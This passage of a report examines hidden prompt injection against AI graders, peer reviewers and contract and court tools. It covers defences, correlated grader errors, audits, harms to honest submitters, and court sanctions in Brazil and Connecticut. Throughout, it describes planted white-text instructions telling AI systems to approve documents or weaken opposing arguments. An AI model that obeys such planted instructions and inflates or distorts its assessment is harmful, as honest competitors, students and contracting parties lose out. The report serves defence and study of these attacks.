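An evaluator with thousands of documents may choose a cheap model, which can be easier to manipulate. Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive work, was less resistant to hidden commands than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). Most of its remaining weakness was in operating a computer through its graphical interface, which a grader doesn't do, so Haiku may compare better as a grader than the overall result suggests.

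### Scoring the evidence instead of the document

An evaluator can also limit how much of the document reaches the scoring step. One model can extract evidence into fixed fields, and a separate step can then apply the rubric to those fields without receiving the document. Judging each criterion separately, as in the Estonian experiment, is a weaker design because it doesn't limit what the scoring step receives if every prompt contains the whole essay.

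Suppose a buyer wants to check a supplier's contract against company policy. The extracting model might return this:

| Field | Permitted answers | Answer | Quotation from the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renews automatically | Yes, no, not found | Yes | "shall renew for successive terms of one year" |
| Notice needed to cancel | Number of days, not found | 90 | "not less than ninety days before expiry" |
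| Cap on the supplier's liability | Amount, no cap, not found | Not found | None |

Ordinary software checks that each answer is permitted and that the quoted words appear on the visible page. A formula then applies the buyer's policy. If the buyer accepts at most 60 days' notice, the 90-day period in the second field fails, and a lawyer reviews the missing liability cap. The formula can't follow a planted instruction to approve the contract, because there is no field for that instruction and the formula only processes values such as the number 90.

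The extracting model still reads the whole contract, so planted text can lead it to overlook the renewal clause and answer "no". Software can check a quotation more easily than it can confirm that a clause is absent. The buyer could add a text search for "renew" and send the contract to a lawyer if the search and the model disagree.

Some rubrics need more judgment than a formula can provide. If a second model has to decide whether a quoted argument is convincing, a submitter could put an instruction in a sentence the first model is likely to quote. Short quotations can also omit context, such as a contract's definition of a word or the way an essay develops its argument.

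False claims in visible text pass through this design unchanged. An invented degree fits the qualifications field, and the quotation supporting it does appear in the document.

One of Guo and colleagues' training tasks resembles extraction. The model must find the latest city name in a message, choosing from a short list, and return it in a fixed format. Because a program can check the answer, developers can train this behaviour directly, so training may protect extraction more reliably than it protects scoring.

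### Why a second grader may fail with the first

Adding a second grader helps only if the two graders don't always fail on the same documents. Suppose a planted sentence fools each grader on 30 of every 100 manipulated documents, and a person checks any document on which they disagree. If the failures are independent, both graders will fail on 9 documents (0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09). If both fail on the same 30, the second grader adds no protection.

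Most real pairs probably fall somewhere between these extremes. If p is each grader's failure rate and ρ is the correlation between their failures, then

share on which both fail = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

The correlation is 0 for independent failures and 1 if the graders always fail together.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how strongly models' errors correlate when they choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Although they came from three companies, they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Pairing a leading model with a smaller open one gave a correlation of only 0.07.

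*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine mostly older models that had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 questions. If their errors were independent, fewer than one such question would be expected. Some of these questions were ambiguous even to people, so a few of the errors may be reasonable readings.

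The table applies these correlations to the two graders in the example.

| Correlation | Source of the figure | Both fail, per 100 | Only one fails, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent failures | 9 | 42 |
| 0.07 | Leading model with smaller open model, Hossain and colleagues | 10 | 39 |
| 0.39 | Average pair among nine models, Kohli | 17 | 26 |
| 0.56 | Three leading models, Hossain and colleagues | 21 | 18 |
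| 1 | Failures on the same documents | 30 | 0 |

With two leading models, the second grader would therefore catch only 9 of the 30 failures, instead of the 21 it would catch if their errors were independent. However, both studies measured ordinary errors, and models may share failures more or less often on manipulated documents.

The closest evidence to document assessment comes from résumés. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between errors was about 0.65. Part of this correlation may come from mistakes in the human ratings used to measure the models' errors. If a person rated a résumé too low, both models could appear to rate it too high. More accurate models' errors were also more strongly correlated, so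 replacing both graders with better ones could reduce errors but make the graders less independent.

Adding more models and taking a majority vote has the same weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law? (2026)*, a vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

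Even a different kind of grader may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with Jev, a specialised model for making decisions, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors.

Choosing a grader that resists manipulation can help more than adding a second grader. In the Michigan State experiments, direct orders always worked on Llama but rarely on Claude. Llama would therefore fail whenever Claude did, so adding it might not reduce the number of failures. Averaging their scores would be worse than using Claude alone, because Llama's inflated scores would raise the average.

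The smaller open models in the study by Hossain and colleagues shared few errors with the leading ones, but they were right only about two thirds of the time. An evaluator who used one as an additional grader would have to resolve many disagreements over honest documents.

### Grading again without a suspicious passage

Repeating the assessment with the same model mainly reveals random variation, because a planted sentence that works every time will inflate every score. Grading the document again without a suspicious passage is more informative. If an essay loses six points when the evaluator removes one off-topic sentence, that sentence probably affected the score. The evaluator should also remove a few ordinary sentences of similar length, one at a time, to see how much the score usually changes. A large drop alone is weak evidence of manipulation, because removing the main result of an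 honest paper can also lower its score.

An evaluator who doesn't know which passage to test can remove each paragraph in turn and reassess the document, but a document with 20 paragraphs then needs 20 extra assessments. At AAAI's cost of just under a dollar per review, that could come to about $460,000 for all its papers, so the method suits documents that have already raised suspicion. It can also miss an instruction that the submitter planted several times, because the other copies remain after the evaluator removes one.

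### Testing before use and auditing afterwards

An evaluator can plant manipulations in its own test documents and compare each document with an unaltered copy, as Karjus and colleagues did with the Estonian essays. For a fuller test, the evaluator could also grade a copy with a harmless sentence of the same length in the same place, and grade the unaltered document a second time.

Suppose 25% of scores rise when the system regrades unaltered essays, 26% rise when a harmless sentence is added, and 60% rise when an instruction to the grader is added. The instruction's effect is then about 34 percentage points, the difference between 60% and 26%. An evaluator who skipped the first two tests would put the effect at 60 points, overstating the danger, and might reject a defence that works.

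The test has to use the complete system, including the conversion software. Some of the test documents should score just below the cut-off, where a small rise changes the result. The planted texts should include false claims and fabricated examples as well as commands to the grader. If the system uses two graders, the evaluator can count how often both fail on the same document instead of multiplying their failure rates.

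To show that at most about 1% of such attacks succeed, an evaluator has to test about 300 planted texts and find that none of them work. The evaluator needs to repeat the test whenever the model, prompt or conversion software changes.

Defences tested only on known attacks have done worse against attackers who adapt. An evaluator should therefore let some testers see the scores and revise their attacks, as a document's author can do with a stand-in model.

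Once the system is in use, random audits can reveal manipulations that raised no alarm. A person marks a random sample of documents without seeing the AI grader's scores, then compares the two sets of scores. If 1% of documents contain a successful manipulation, a sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance, though the person still has to recognise that the score is wrong. Checking only the documents that a guard flagged would reveal false alarms but not missed attacks.

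### Persuasive writing with little substance

These measures offer little protection against a submitter who writes persuasively about weak work. Such text contains no instruction for the model to ignore. The extracting model can fill every field with genuine quotations, and a second grader may well reward the same style. Removing a confident paragraph and checking whether the score drops doesn't separate persuasive style from a good argument, because removing either lowers the score. The evaluator can include such writing in a test only if experts have first agreed on what score each document deserves.

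An evaluator can correct for one feature of style if it is easy to measure. OpenAI does this for length in HealthBench Professional, a test that uses rubrics to score AI answers to medical questions. Longer answers have more chances to satisfy a criterion, so OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so the deduction lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7.

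A correction for length could penalise a student whose answer needs the extra space. It also wouldn't affect a short paragraph that makes a weak result sound important. To judge the result itself, the evaluator needs evidence from outside the text, which could come from running the author's code or asking the student to explain the answer in person.

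## How a manipulated score becomes a decision, and who loses

An inflated score does harm when someone acts on it, and the amount of harm depends on how the evaluator uses the score. Some evaluators rank documents against each other, and others compare each score with a pass mark. A contract tool may produce only a list of the clauses it found, with no score. Sometimes the output is only advice to a person who makes the decision.

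### The same shift in four kinds of decision

Only the order matters in a ranking, so a grader that marks every document 40 points too low produces the same ranking as an accurate one. Manipulation does more damage than general harshness or leniency because it raises one document's score and leaves the others unchanged.

With a pass mark, the level of the scores matters too. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compared seven models with teaching assistants who had marked real student projects out of 100. Claude Opus 5.5 marked 41.2 points lower than the teaching assistants on average, but its marks had the highest correlation with theirs (0.74). Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 6.3 points lower on average but had the weakest correlation (0.46). Opus would be the better choice for picking the ten best projects but a poor one for a course with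 a pass mark of 50, because it would typically fail a project the teaching assistants would give 85. Some of the harshness may come from the test conditions, because the models had no report on whether the code ran and used a slightly different rubric from the teaching assistants.

A small error also matters far more to students near a grade boundary than to those in the middle of a band, whose grade it doesn't change. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), an AI grader gave handwritten university exams an average of 0.68 marks more than the human marker did. The study concludes that the grader is reliable enough to assist an instructor, but not to replace one for students near a boundary. Students just below a boundary also need the smallest rise to reach the next grade, so they have the most to gain from putting an instruction to the grader in their answers.

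A tool that searches a contract for clauses either lists the renewal clause or leaves it out, with no smaller error in between. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, points out that a lawyer can look up an invented citation, but the output gives no sign that something is missing. The lawyer can find the omission only by redoing the work the tool was supposed to save.

Terms missing from the document itself are also hard to spot. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and tested leading models and two commercial review tools on them. The best system caught 71 of the errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that no system caught were all deletions of information from the paper. If contract tools have the same weakness, a supplier might do better to leave out an inconvenient term than to disguise it.

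When a manipulated score is only advice, other opinions dilute it. Suppose an editor averages four ratings, one of them from an AI reviewer, and a hidden prompt raises that rating by 2.65 points, as in the experiment by Ye and colleagues. The average rises by only 0.66 points. Baumann and colleagues studied 8,015 papers that had at least one human and one AI review, and found that human scores matched final decisions better than AI scores did. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper has the higher average human score about 82% of the time and the higher average AI score about 71% of the time. The committees evidently didn't just follow the AI scores, but these figures can't show how often an inflated review changed a close decision.

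### Twenty places out of 250

Suppose a conference accepts the 250 highest-scoring papers out of 1,000. Twenty papers contain a manipulation that moves all of them from below the cutoff to above it, and nothing else changes.

| | Without manipulation | With manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Honest papers accepted | 250 | 230 |
| Honest papers rejected | 730 | 750 |
| Manipulated papers accepted | 0 | 20 |
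| Manipulated papers rejected | 20 | 0 |

The 20 honest papers that would have ranked 231st to 250th are rejected, which lowers the acceptance rate for all 980 honest papers from 25.5% to 23.5%. The other 960 get the same decision as before.

The displaced authors cannot tell that manipulation caused their rejection. Only 20 of the 750 rejected honest papers would have been accepted without it, and good papers are often rejected anyway. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) cites an experiment at NeurIPS 2021 in which two independent committees each reviewed the same 882 submissions. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected about half, so an author who narrowly misses acceptance will reasonably blame bad luck.

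If the organisers found the manipulated papers before announcing the decisions, they could repair the damage by removing those papers and moving everyone else up. They might find hidden text, but they would have little chance of finding papers that rose through changes in presentation alone. In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026), such changes raised AI ratings by an average of 1.21 points.

Twenty successful manipulations is probably high for a conference of this size. If three quarters of the manipulators start below the acceptance line and about half of those gain enough to cross it, about 50 authors, or one in 20, would have to try for 20 to succeed. If 1% of authors tried, close to the rate Zhang and colleagues detected in résumés, only about four honest papers would lose their places.

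If the conference accepted every paper above a pass mark, with no limit on places, the same 20 manipulations would displace nobody. It would accept 270 papers instead of 250, and the harm would fall on people who rely on the result. But if the organisers then raised the mark to get back to 250, honest authors would again lose out.

### Whether people correct a wrong assessment

Many organisations rely on a person to catch mistakes. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, 80% of organisations that use AI hiring tools say they don't reject applicants without human review.

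*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested how effective that review is by asking 528 people to choose candidates for 16 jobs with the help of simulated AI recommendations. The candidates were equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men, and the researchers controlled how strongly the recommendations favoured one group. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one. When the AI was severely biased, they chose the candidates it favoured about 90% of the time.

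That result is worrying for anyone who relies on a human check, but it doesn't show that people would accept 90% of manipulated scores. The candidates were equally qualified, so people comparing a single pair of résumés had no evidence that the recommendation was wrong. A careful recruiter would have more to notice if a weak applicant had hidden a list of skills in a résumé.

Law students did much better with an AI assistant whose recommendations they could check against the case file. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) studied debt cases in Los Angeles in which the court can rule for the company that bought the debt because the debtor hasn't responded (*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*). They built an assistant that checks seven legal requirements, recommends an answer for each and quotes the passage behind each answer. Sixty-six law students each reviewed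 12 cases, half the group with the assistant and half without.

The students with the assistant judged the average requirement 6.0% more accurately and 25.9% faster. They caught most of the AI's mistakes but accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right. The assistant didn't help students find faults in the chain of ownership of the debt. Six of the cases had such a fault, and both groups found only half of them.

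The same study shows that human review without AI can be poor. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had ruled for the debt buyer. In 4% they found defects that should have prevented the judgment, in 10% inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and in 32% errors that required an amendment before judgment. Removing the AI would therefore not restore a reliable check.

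Quotations from the source can also make wrong advice more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), access to a language model raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the physicians thought a cited source supported the model's answer, they adopted correct advice more often (77% instead of 34%) but resisted wrong advice less often (35% instead of 92%). These judgments about the sources were the physicians' own, and they may have rated a source more favorably when they already believed the advice. The result still matters for document review because a submitter who plants a false claim also supplies the quotation that supports it.

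Teachers change AI marks when they check them properly. In *PyEvalAI* (2025), tutors reviewed 277 AI-graded student solutions and changed the score in about a third of cases. They left both the score and the written feedback unchanged in 57.8%. The study didn't compare tutors with each other, so some changes may reflect ordinary disagreement between markers.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output, and reviews of the wider research disagree about how common it is. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites a 2017 meta-analysis in which faulty medical software made a wrong clinical judgment 26% more likely. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four others. Five of the nine used workers from a crowdsourcing website, who had little reason to be careful. The evidence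 was much weaker for experts doing their normal work, and all four studies that found no bias tested such experts.

A human check therefore helps, but it isn't enough. It works best when an expert can quickly compare a specific claim with the document, and is weakest when the AI has left something out or given one overall score. There appears to be no published experiment in which journal editors received a manipulated AI review. The mistakes in the debt cases and the tutors' marking were accidental, but a submitter can choose an error that a busy reader is likely to miss.

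### Judging before or after seeing the score

An evaluator can ask people to record their own judgment before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that this reduces over-reliance on the AI. Recording judgments first also shows how often the person and the AI disagreed, and a document on which they disagree widely deserves another look.

The teaching assistants in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) chose to form an opinion of each piece of work before consulting the AI suggestions. They found that the AI tended to be stricter than they were, so its mistakes usually drew their attention to work that was fine. One assistant was more worried about the opposite mistake, which is the kind that a manipulated score introduces: "If it said it was good when it wasn't, I might skip over something."

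Conferences can also withhold AI input until reviewers have submitted their own reviews. ICLR 2025 did this with AI feedback, according to *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026). That feedback commented on the reviews rather than judging the papers, but a conference could time AI reviews of papers the same way.

The order may matter less than these examples suggest. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed cases more accurately with AI, whether they used it for a first or a second opinion. But the trial measured overall performance, and an improvement in the average can hide what happens in the few cases where the AI is wrong. An evaluator worried about manipulation needs to know about those cases.

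A second model used as a checker can also be influenced by order. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), an AI assessed the points in several reviews of the same paper, and its early judgments affected later ones. It rated one recurring concern as significant every time, with almost identical reasoning, while experts considered the concern only marginally significant.

The main drawback of judging first is that a person who reads every document in full saves little time by using AI. Evidence on the effect of time pressure is mixed, and *Stuck on Suggestions* says the effect may depend on the task. The effect of effort is clearer. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people checked AI suggestions and corrected fewer wrong ones when a correction took extra work.

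Attorneys at the Los Angeles court spend about four minutes on a case with an average of 55 pages, or just over four seconds a page. The law students had up to ten minutes, so the study can't show how well the assistant would work at the court's pace. If a student ran out of time, the website recorded the unanswered requirements as satisfied. In practice, that rule would favor the submitter whenever a check was unfinished, so it would be safer to send unfinished cases to someone else.

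### Who loses in each setting

Honest competitors lose places, as in the example of the 250 papers, and they can also be penalized for disclosing their use of AI. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, three AI reviewers rated a paper lower when it disclosed that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments, although they had not checked the code or data. An author who did not disclose the agent's role would have avoided the penalty.

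A job applicant who is passed over is in a similar position to the displaced author but usually knows even less. The applicant gets a short rejection or no reply instead of reviews, and never sees the résumés that ranked higher. The employer also loses if the person it hires lacks the skills the software reported.

An inflated mark can harm the student who receives it. Schools use marks to decide what a student does next, so a student who passes a threshold through manipulation may miss extra teaching or enter a course that is too difficult. Accidental errors in a student's favour can also do harm. *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026) cites a study in which students learned less when a grader marked their wrong answers as correct, because they were less likely to suspect a mistake.

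With contracts, the loss may come long after the review. Suppose a company pays $40,000 a year for software, and its review tool misses a clause that renews the contract unless the company cancels at least 90 days before the year ends. The company tries to cancel a month before the year ends, discovers the clause, and has to pay another $40,000. If a law firm did the review, its client pays, even though the client never used the tool and may not know that the firm did.

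The debtors in the Los Angeles cases have even less protection, because the debt buyer writes the file and only 6% of defendants in the court's debt collection cases respond. If planted text misled an assistant like the one in the study, the attorney's four-minute check would be the only safeguard against a wrong judgment.

A weak paper harms the people who build on it, and human reviewers also let such papers through. *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026) lists four economics papers, published between 1985 and 2019, that each contained a flawed result the referees had missed. All four eventually drew a correction or a critique. Until a correction or critique appears, readers have reason to trust the result. A manipulated review adds to the problem by making the paper appear to have passed a check that never really took place.

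### People accused by mistake

Attempts to catch manipulation also harm some honest submitters. A detection tool may flag a paper for an unusual font or a contract for a standard legal phrase. If the evaluator rejects every flagged document, an honest submitter who is flagged loses as much as one displaced by a cheat, and may also gain a reputation for dishonesty.

The person accused may also be unable to prove that the guard was wrong. An author can explain why the typesetting software left out a character table, but only if the organisers reveal what the guard found. The organisers have a reason to withhold those details, which would help cheats avoid detection. One co-author can also add white text to a shared file without telling the others, yet a rejection or retraction affects everyone named on the paper. ICML likewise rejected papers over a reviewer's conduct, which affected co-authors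 who may have done nothing wrong.

No public report appears to document an author being punished for a hidden prompt that someone else planted, but Sören Auer came close when he rejected a paper over a hidden prompt that the organisers had planted as a trap. An AI reviewer could make the same mistake without anyone noticing. In *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025), a model that looked for hidden prompts and scored the paper in the same step gave 17 of 100 manipulated papers at least 1.5 points less than their clean versions. When detection and scoring were separate steps, no paper lost that much.

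### How Massachusetts found 1,400 wrong scores

Scoring systems can also fail without an attacker. In 2025, an AI system trained on human-scored essays scored essays in the Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System (MCAS), the state's school tests. According to Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), a temporary technical fault led to wrong scores for about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, or roughly 0.2%.

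A teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell noticed that some scores didn't fit the essays and told the principal and district leaders. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, read three of the essays. She found that one score was off by one point and another by two. The third essay had received 0 out of 7, and she gave it a 6. The state then alerted its contractor, Cognia, which investigated and had the affected essays rescored.

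People also scored 10% of the essays to check the system. If they chose those essays at random, the sample should have included about 140 of the faulty ones. The state says it learned of the problem while districts were checking preliminary results, so either the comparison didn't reveal the fault or nobody acted on it in time. A random audit helps only if someone follows up individual differences between the human and machine scores, because the faulty essays would barely have changed an average over 75,000 essays.

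The public account has two inconsistencies. The article says the fault affected 145 districts, with an average of one or two students in each, but 1,400 essays across 145 districts would average almost ten per district. Crocker-Roberge says the teacher reported the problem in mid-July, within the period for reporting discrepancies, but the Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education's *2025 Assessment and Accountability Reporting Schedule* (2025) gives that period as 6 to 11 August. Districts may have received some results earlier, or one of the dates may be wrong.

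Families had almost no part in this process. Districts reported discrepancies, and families were not due to receive individual reports until late September. Under the department's *2026 Assessment and Accountability Reporting Schedule* (2026), families can see preliminary scores on 14 August, four days after the reporting period ends.

The state also has a formal score appeal, but the pupils in Lowell couldn't have used it. Rules published by the Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education limit it to the grade 10 tests in English and mathematics, and only a school superintendent or a delegate can file one. If the superintendent refuses, a parent can take the refusal to the school committee. If the state's education commissioner agrees to an appeal, two professional scorers mark the answers again, and the score can go down as well as up.

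### Why inflated scores rarely come to light

Texas rescores tests on a much larger scale. The state uses an automated engine, which officials distinguish from generative AI such as ChatGPT, to score written answers in the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR). Schools requested 64,489 rescores of reading tests in spring 2026, up from 2,758 two years earlier, according to KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026). People did all the rescoring and raised more than 13,300 scores.

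The computer had originally graded 58% of the raised scores and people the other 42%. People review only about a quarter of all scores, so they don't appear more accurate than the computer. The comparison is rough, though, because districts chose which tests to submit and people may have scored the harder answers.

Texas automatically rescores a test that falls one point short of the next performance level, because a small error there changes the outcome. For other tests, the district has to request a rescore and pay $50 for each score that doesn't change. Dallas submitted more than 5,100 tests, and 34% came back with a higher score, so it could owe up to about $170,000 for the rest. Other districts used their own forecasts to decide which tests to submit. KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026) reports that Northside submitted 60 tests from a single campus and three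 reached a higher level. A student's chance of a correction therefore depends partly on the district's budget and on whether the result could improve a school's rating.

A correction can reach people who never complained. In a separate review, Texas lowered no scores and gave about 27,200 students extra credit for short typed answers that its fixed scoring rules had rejected. The automated engine had not graded any of these answers. Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026) reports that the extra credit improved the ratings of nine schools and five districts.

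Nearly all these corrections began with a score that looked too low. In CT Mirror, a Connecticut student wrote about a school's AI grader that had a button for disputing marks, and asked how many students had simply accepted a wrong score. Far fewer people will dispute a score that is too high. The student is pleased, the school's rating may benefit, and a district that disputed the score would be paying to make its own results worse. Manipulation is meant to raise a score, so a system that relies on complaints will almost never find it. The evaluator has to check some high scores without being asked.

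## Who answers for a manipulated assessment

The submitter who planted the text is the most obvious person to put right the harm from a manipulated assessment, but responsibility may also fall on the evaluator who relied on the result, the evaluator's advisers, who may have failed to check it, and the supplier whose tool followed the planted instructions. Different rules apply to each of them. The known court decisions on planted text all concern documents filed in lawsuits, so the law for contracts, exams and job applications has to be worked out from older rules.

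### Two lawyers fined in Brazil

On 12 May 2026 a labour court in Parauapebas, in the Brazilian state of Pará, fined two lawyers about R$84,250 (US$16,000), 10% of the amount in dispute. Their client, a machine operator on a farm, was suing his employer for overtime and other payments. The lawyers had added a line in white type to his claim, telling any AI system to contest the claim superficially and not to challenge the documents.

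Brazilian labour courts use an AI tool called Galileu to analyse filings and help draft decisions. TNOnline's *Advogadas são multadas por tentativa de manipular IA para obter vantagem* reports that Galileu raised an alert and blocked the hidden text. Daniel Sagin, who chairs the AI committee of the Mato Grosso bar association, writes in *Quando a petição vira armadilha* that the court itself noticed something odd about the document. TNOnline's account is probably right, since it is attributed to the decision. The judge may well have checked the file after the alert, which would fit Sagin's account.

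The lawyers deny trying to influence the judge. O Liberal's *OAB do Pará suspende advogadas que usaram 'código invisível' para enganar IA* reports their explanation that the line was meant for the employer's lawyers and would protect their client from AI. The wording fits their claim about the intended target, because contesting a claim is the defendant's job. But secretly weakening an opponent's defence is also an attempt to distort the case, and the judge held that the line was aimed at the tools of both the opponent and the court.

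The employer never filed a defence, so the line had no defence to weaken. The judge ruled that this made no difference, because the wrong was complete once the lawyers filed the document. He could have fined them up to 20%, and Sagin lists the lack of actual harm among the reasons for the lower figure.

Brazil's code of civil procedure normally leaves the punishment of lawyers to the bar. The judge ruled that this protection covers a lawyer's work for a client but not sabotage of the court's systems. He fined the lawyers but not the client, who had no part in drafting the document and won some of his claims. The bar association of Pará also suspended both lawyers for 30 days.

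The fine may not be final. One of the lawyers said she had no access to the case file before the judgment, according to Tarde's *Advogadas são condenadas e afastadas após uso de IA em ação judicial*. In October 2026, Veja's *Justiça dos EUA cita caso brasileiro sobre tentativa de manipular inteligência artificial* reported that both lawyers still hoped to have the decision reversed.

### When the client or a colleague is involved

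Judges have disagreed about whether a client should be fined for a lawyer's hidden prompt. In Bahia, another Brazilian state, a lawyer put a line of white text at the end of a worker's appeal, asking for every request to be granted. Galileu flagged part of the line, and court staff revealed the rest by copying the text into Word. The judge in charge of the case wanted to fine the worker as well as the lawyer, but her two colleagues outvoted her. The regional labour court, TRT-5, fined only the lawyer, at 10% of the amount in dispute plus R$30,000. It also referred him to the bar, the federal police and federal prosecutors.

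The panel ignored the hidden line when it decided the appeal and awarded the worker overtime that the lower court had refused. A court that dismissed a case because of a hidden prompt would punish a client who may not have known about it.

A client can be penalized for its attorney's conduct. According to Estado de Minas' *Prompt injection em petições deflagra multas a advogados* (2026), Brazil's Superior Court of Justice fined a municipality 10% of the amount in dispute because its attorney's appeal contained a hidden command. The article promotes a company's prompt detector, so it is weaker evidence than the Bahia decision itself.

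Lawyers have also blamed colleagues. Brazil's Supreme Court fined a lawyer R$5,000 in September 2026 over a hidden command to reject all GPT commands. He said that another lawyer had prepared the document and he had only filed it, according to Folha Popular's *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema*. The court rejected this defence. A technical note by the intelligence centre of the Minas Gerais courts, CIJMG (2026), treats prompt injection as deliberate by nature. This fits the person who hides the text, but the person who files it may not know it is there. Smith points out that a solicitor could unknowingly pass on a client's document containing a hidden instruction.

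### A court that used no AI to review filings

In August 2026 a judge in Connecticut punished a plaintiff for hiding a prompt in a motion, although the court had no AI system for it to influence. The plaintiff, who represented himself in *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, had asked for a default, a ruling against an opponent who fails to respond in time. A clerk refused. On 24 July he filed a new motion in which he used tiny white text to instruct any AI model to agree with him and work towards reversing the clerk's decision.

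Unusual white space on the page revealed the hidden text. Judge Walter Spader ordered the plaintiff to explain it and warned him about concealing text. The plaintiff then hid more messages in later filings, including a greeting to the reader on the morning of the hearing.

The plaintiff defended the hidden prompt in his filing as an audit of the court. Some of its orders contained only the word "DENIED", and he wanted to know whether anyone was reading his filings. *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes the judge's account of the hearing, where he called part of the text a copying mistake and the later messages a joke. He later told a journalist that either the court had no AI reviewer and nobody would find the text, or an AI would read it and thereby confirm that the court used one (Koebler, 2026, *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*).

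Spader did not believe him. A party concerned about a court's use of AI can say so in visible words, which the other side can answer. Spader treated the choice to hide the text as evidence of a bad purpose. The plaintiff's argument also leaves out a third outcome, in which an AI system follows the instruction and nobody notices. A genuine audit could have used an instruction to produce a harmless marker, as ICML's traps did, instead of one to rule in the plaintiff's favour.

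Spader wrote that "the wrong lies in the attempt" because any reader of the filing might have used an AI tool. He compared the hidden text to an ex parte communication, in which one party speaks to the judge without the other's knowledge. Connecticut had recently adopted a rule on AI in court filings, but it requires people to check what AI produces and doesn't cover text planted for AI to read. Spader therefore relied on the duty of good faith and the court's general power to protect its proceedings.

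He let the lawsuit continue but withdrew the plaintiff's right to file electronically, so the plaintiff has to deliver future documents on paper and in person. The sanction also suits the method, because white text is lost when a document is printed.

Joel Bush and Charles Gray, partners at the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend, describe Spader's decision as apparently the first of its kind in the United States (Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*). Spader found no American precedent and cited the Parauapebas decision as an illustration after using Google's Gemini to translate it. His own decision, from a state trial court, doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but it rests on duties of good faith and honesty that exist in every US court.

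### Submitters outside court

Other submitters answer to whoever runs the process they tried to cheat. A journal can retract an article, as Taylor & Francis did, and a university can treat a hidden instruction as academic misconduct. Bush and Gray add that people who aren't lawyers may still face claims for fraud, unfair competition or unlawful access to a computer, but they cite no case in which such a claim succeeded over a hidden prompt in an application.

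Patent applicants who try to manipulate an AI review could lose much more than a fine. Bush and Gray explain that the US patent office uses AI to search the text of applications, and that a court can declare a patent unenforceable if the applicant deceived the office. The court normally needs proof that the applicant meant to deceive and that the office would not have granted the patent otherwise. A hidden prompt that failed might therefore leave the patent enforceable, although the office could still discipline whoever filed the application.

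### Text hidden in a contract

Courts can punish an attempt to mislead them even if it fails, but someone who wants to get out of a contract because they were deceived usually has to show that the deception worked. No public decision appears to deal with text planted to mislead a contract review tool.

Suppose a supplier's draft contract contains a visible renewal clause on page 31 and a hidden instruction for any AI tool to report that the contract ends after one year. The buyer's tool follows the instruction, and the buyer signs without reading page 31.

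The default rule favours the supplier. In *L'Estrange v Graucob* (1934), an English court held a café owner to small print she hadn't read, because she had signed it. American courts generally start from the same duty to read. But the exception for fraud and misrepresentation is just as well settled, and the buyer would rely on it.

A misrepresentation is a false statement that leads someone to agree to a contract. It becomes fraud if the person making it knows it is false or doesn't care whether it is true. The usual remedy is to cancel the contract, and a victim of fraud can also claim damages. In this example the supplier wrote the renewal clause, so it knew the hidden line was false. It would also struggle to give an innocent reason for making the line white.

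The argument is slightly harder to make if the hidden line is only an instruction for the tool to skip page 31, since an instruction isn't a statement. But the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of US contract law, treats an act intended to stop someone from learning a fact as equivalent to claiming that the fact does not exist.

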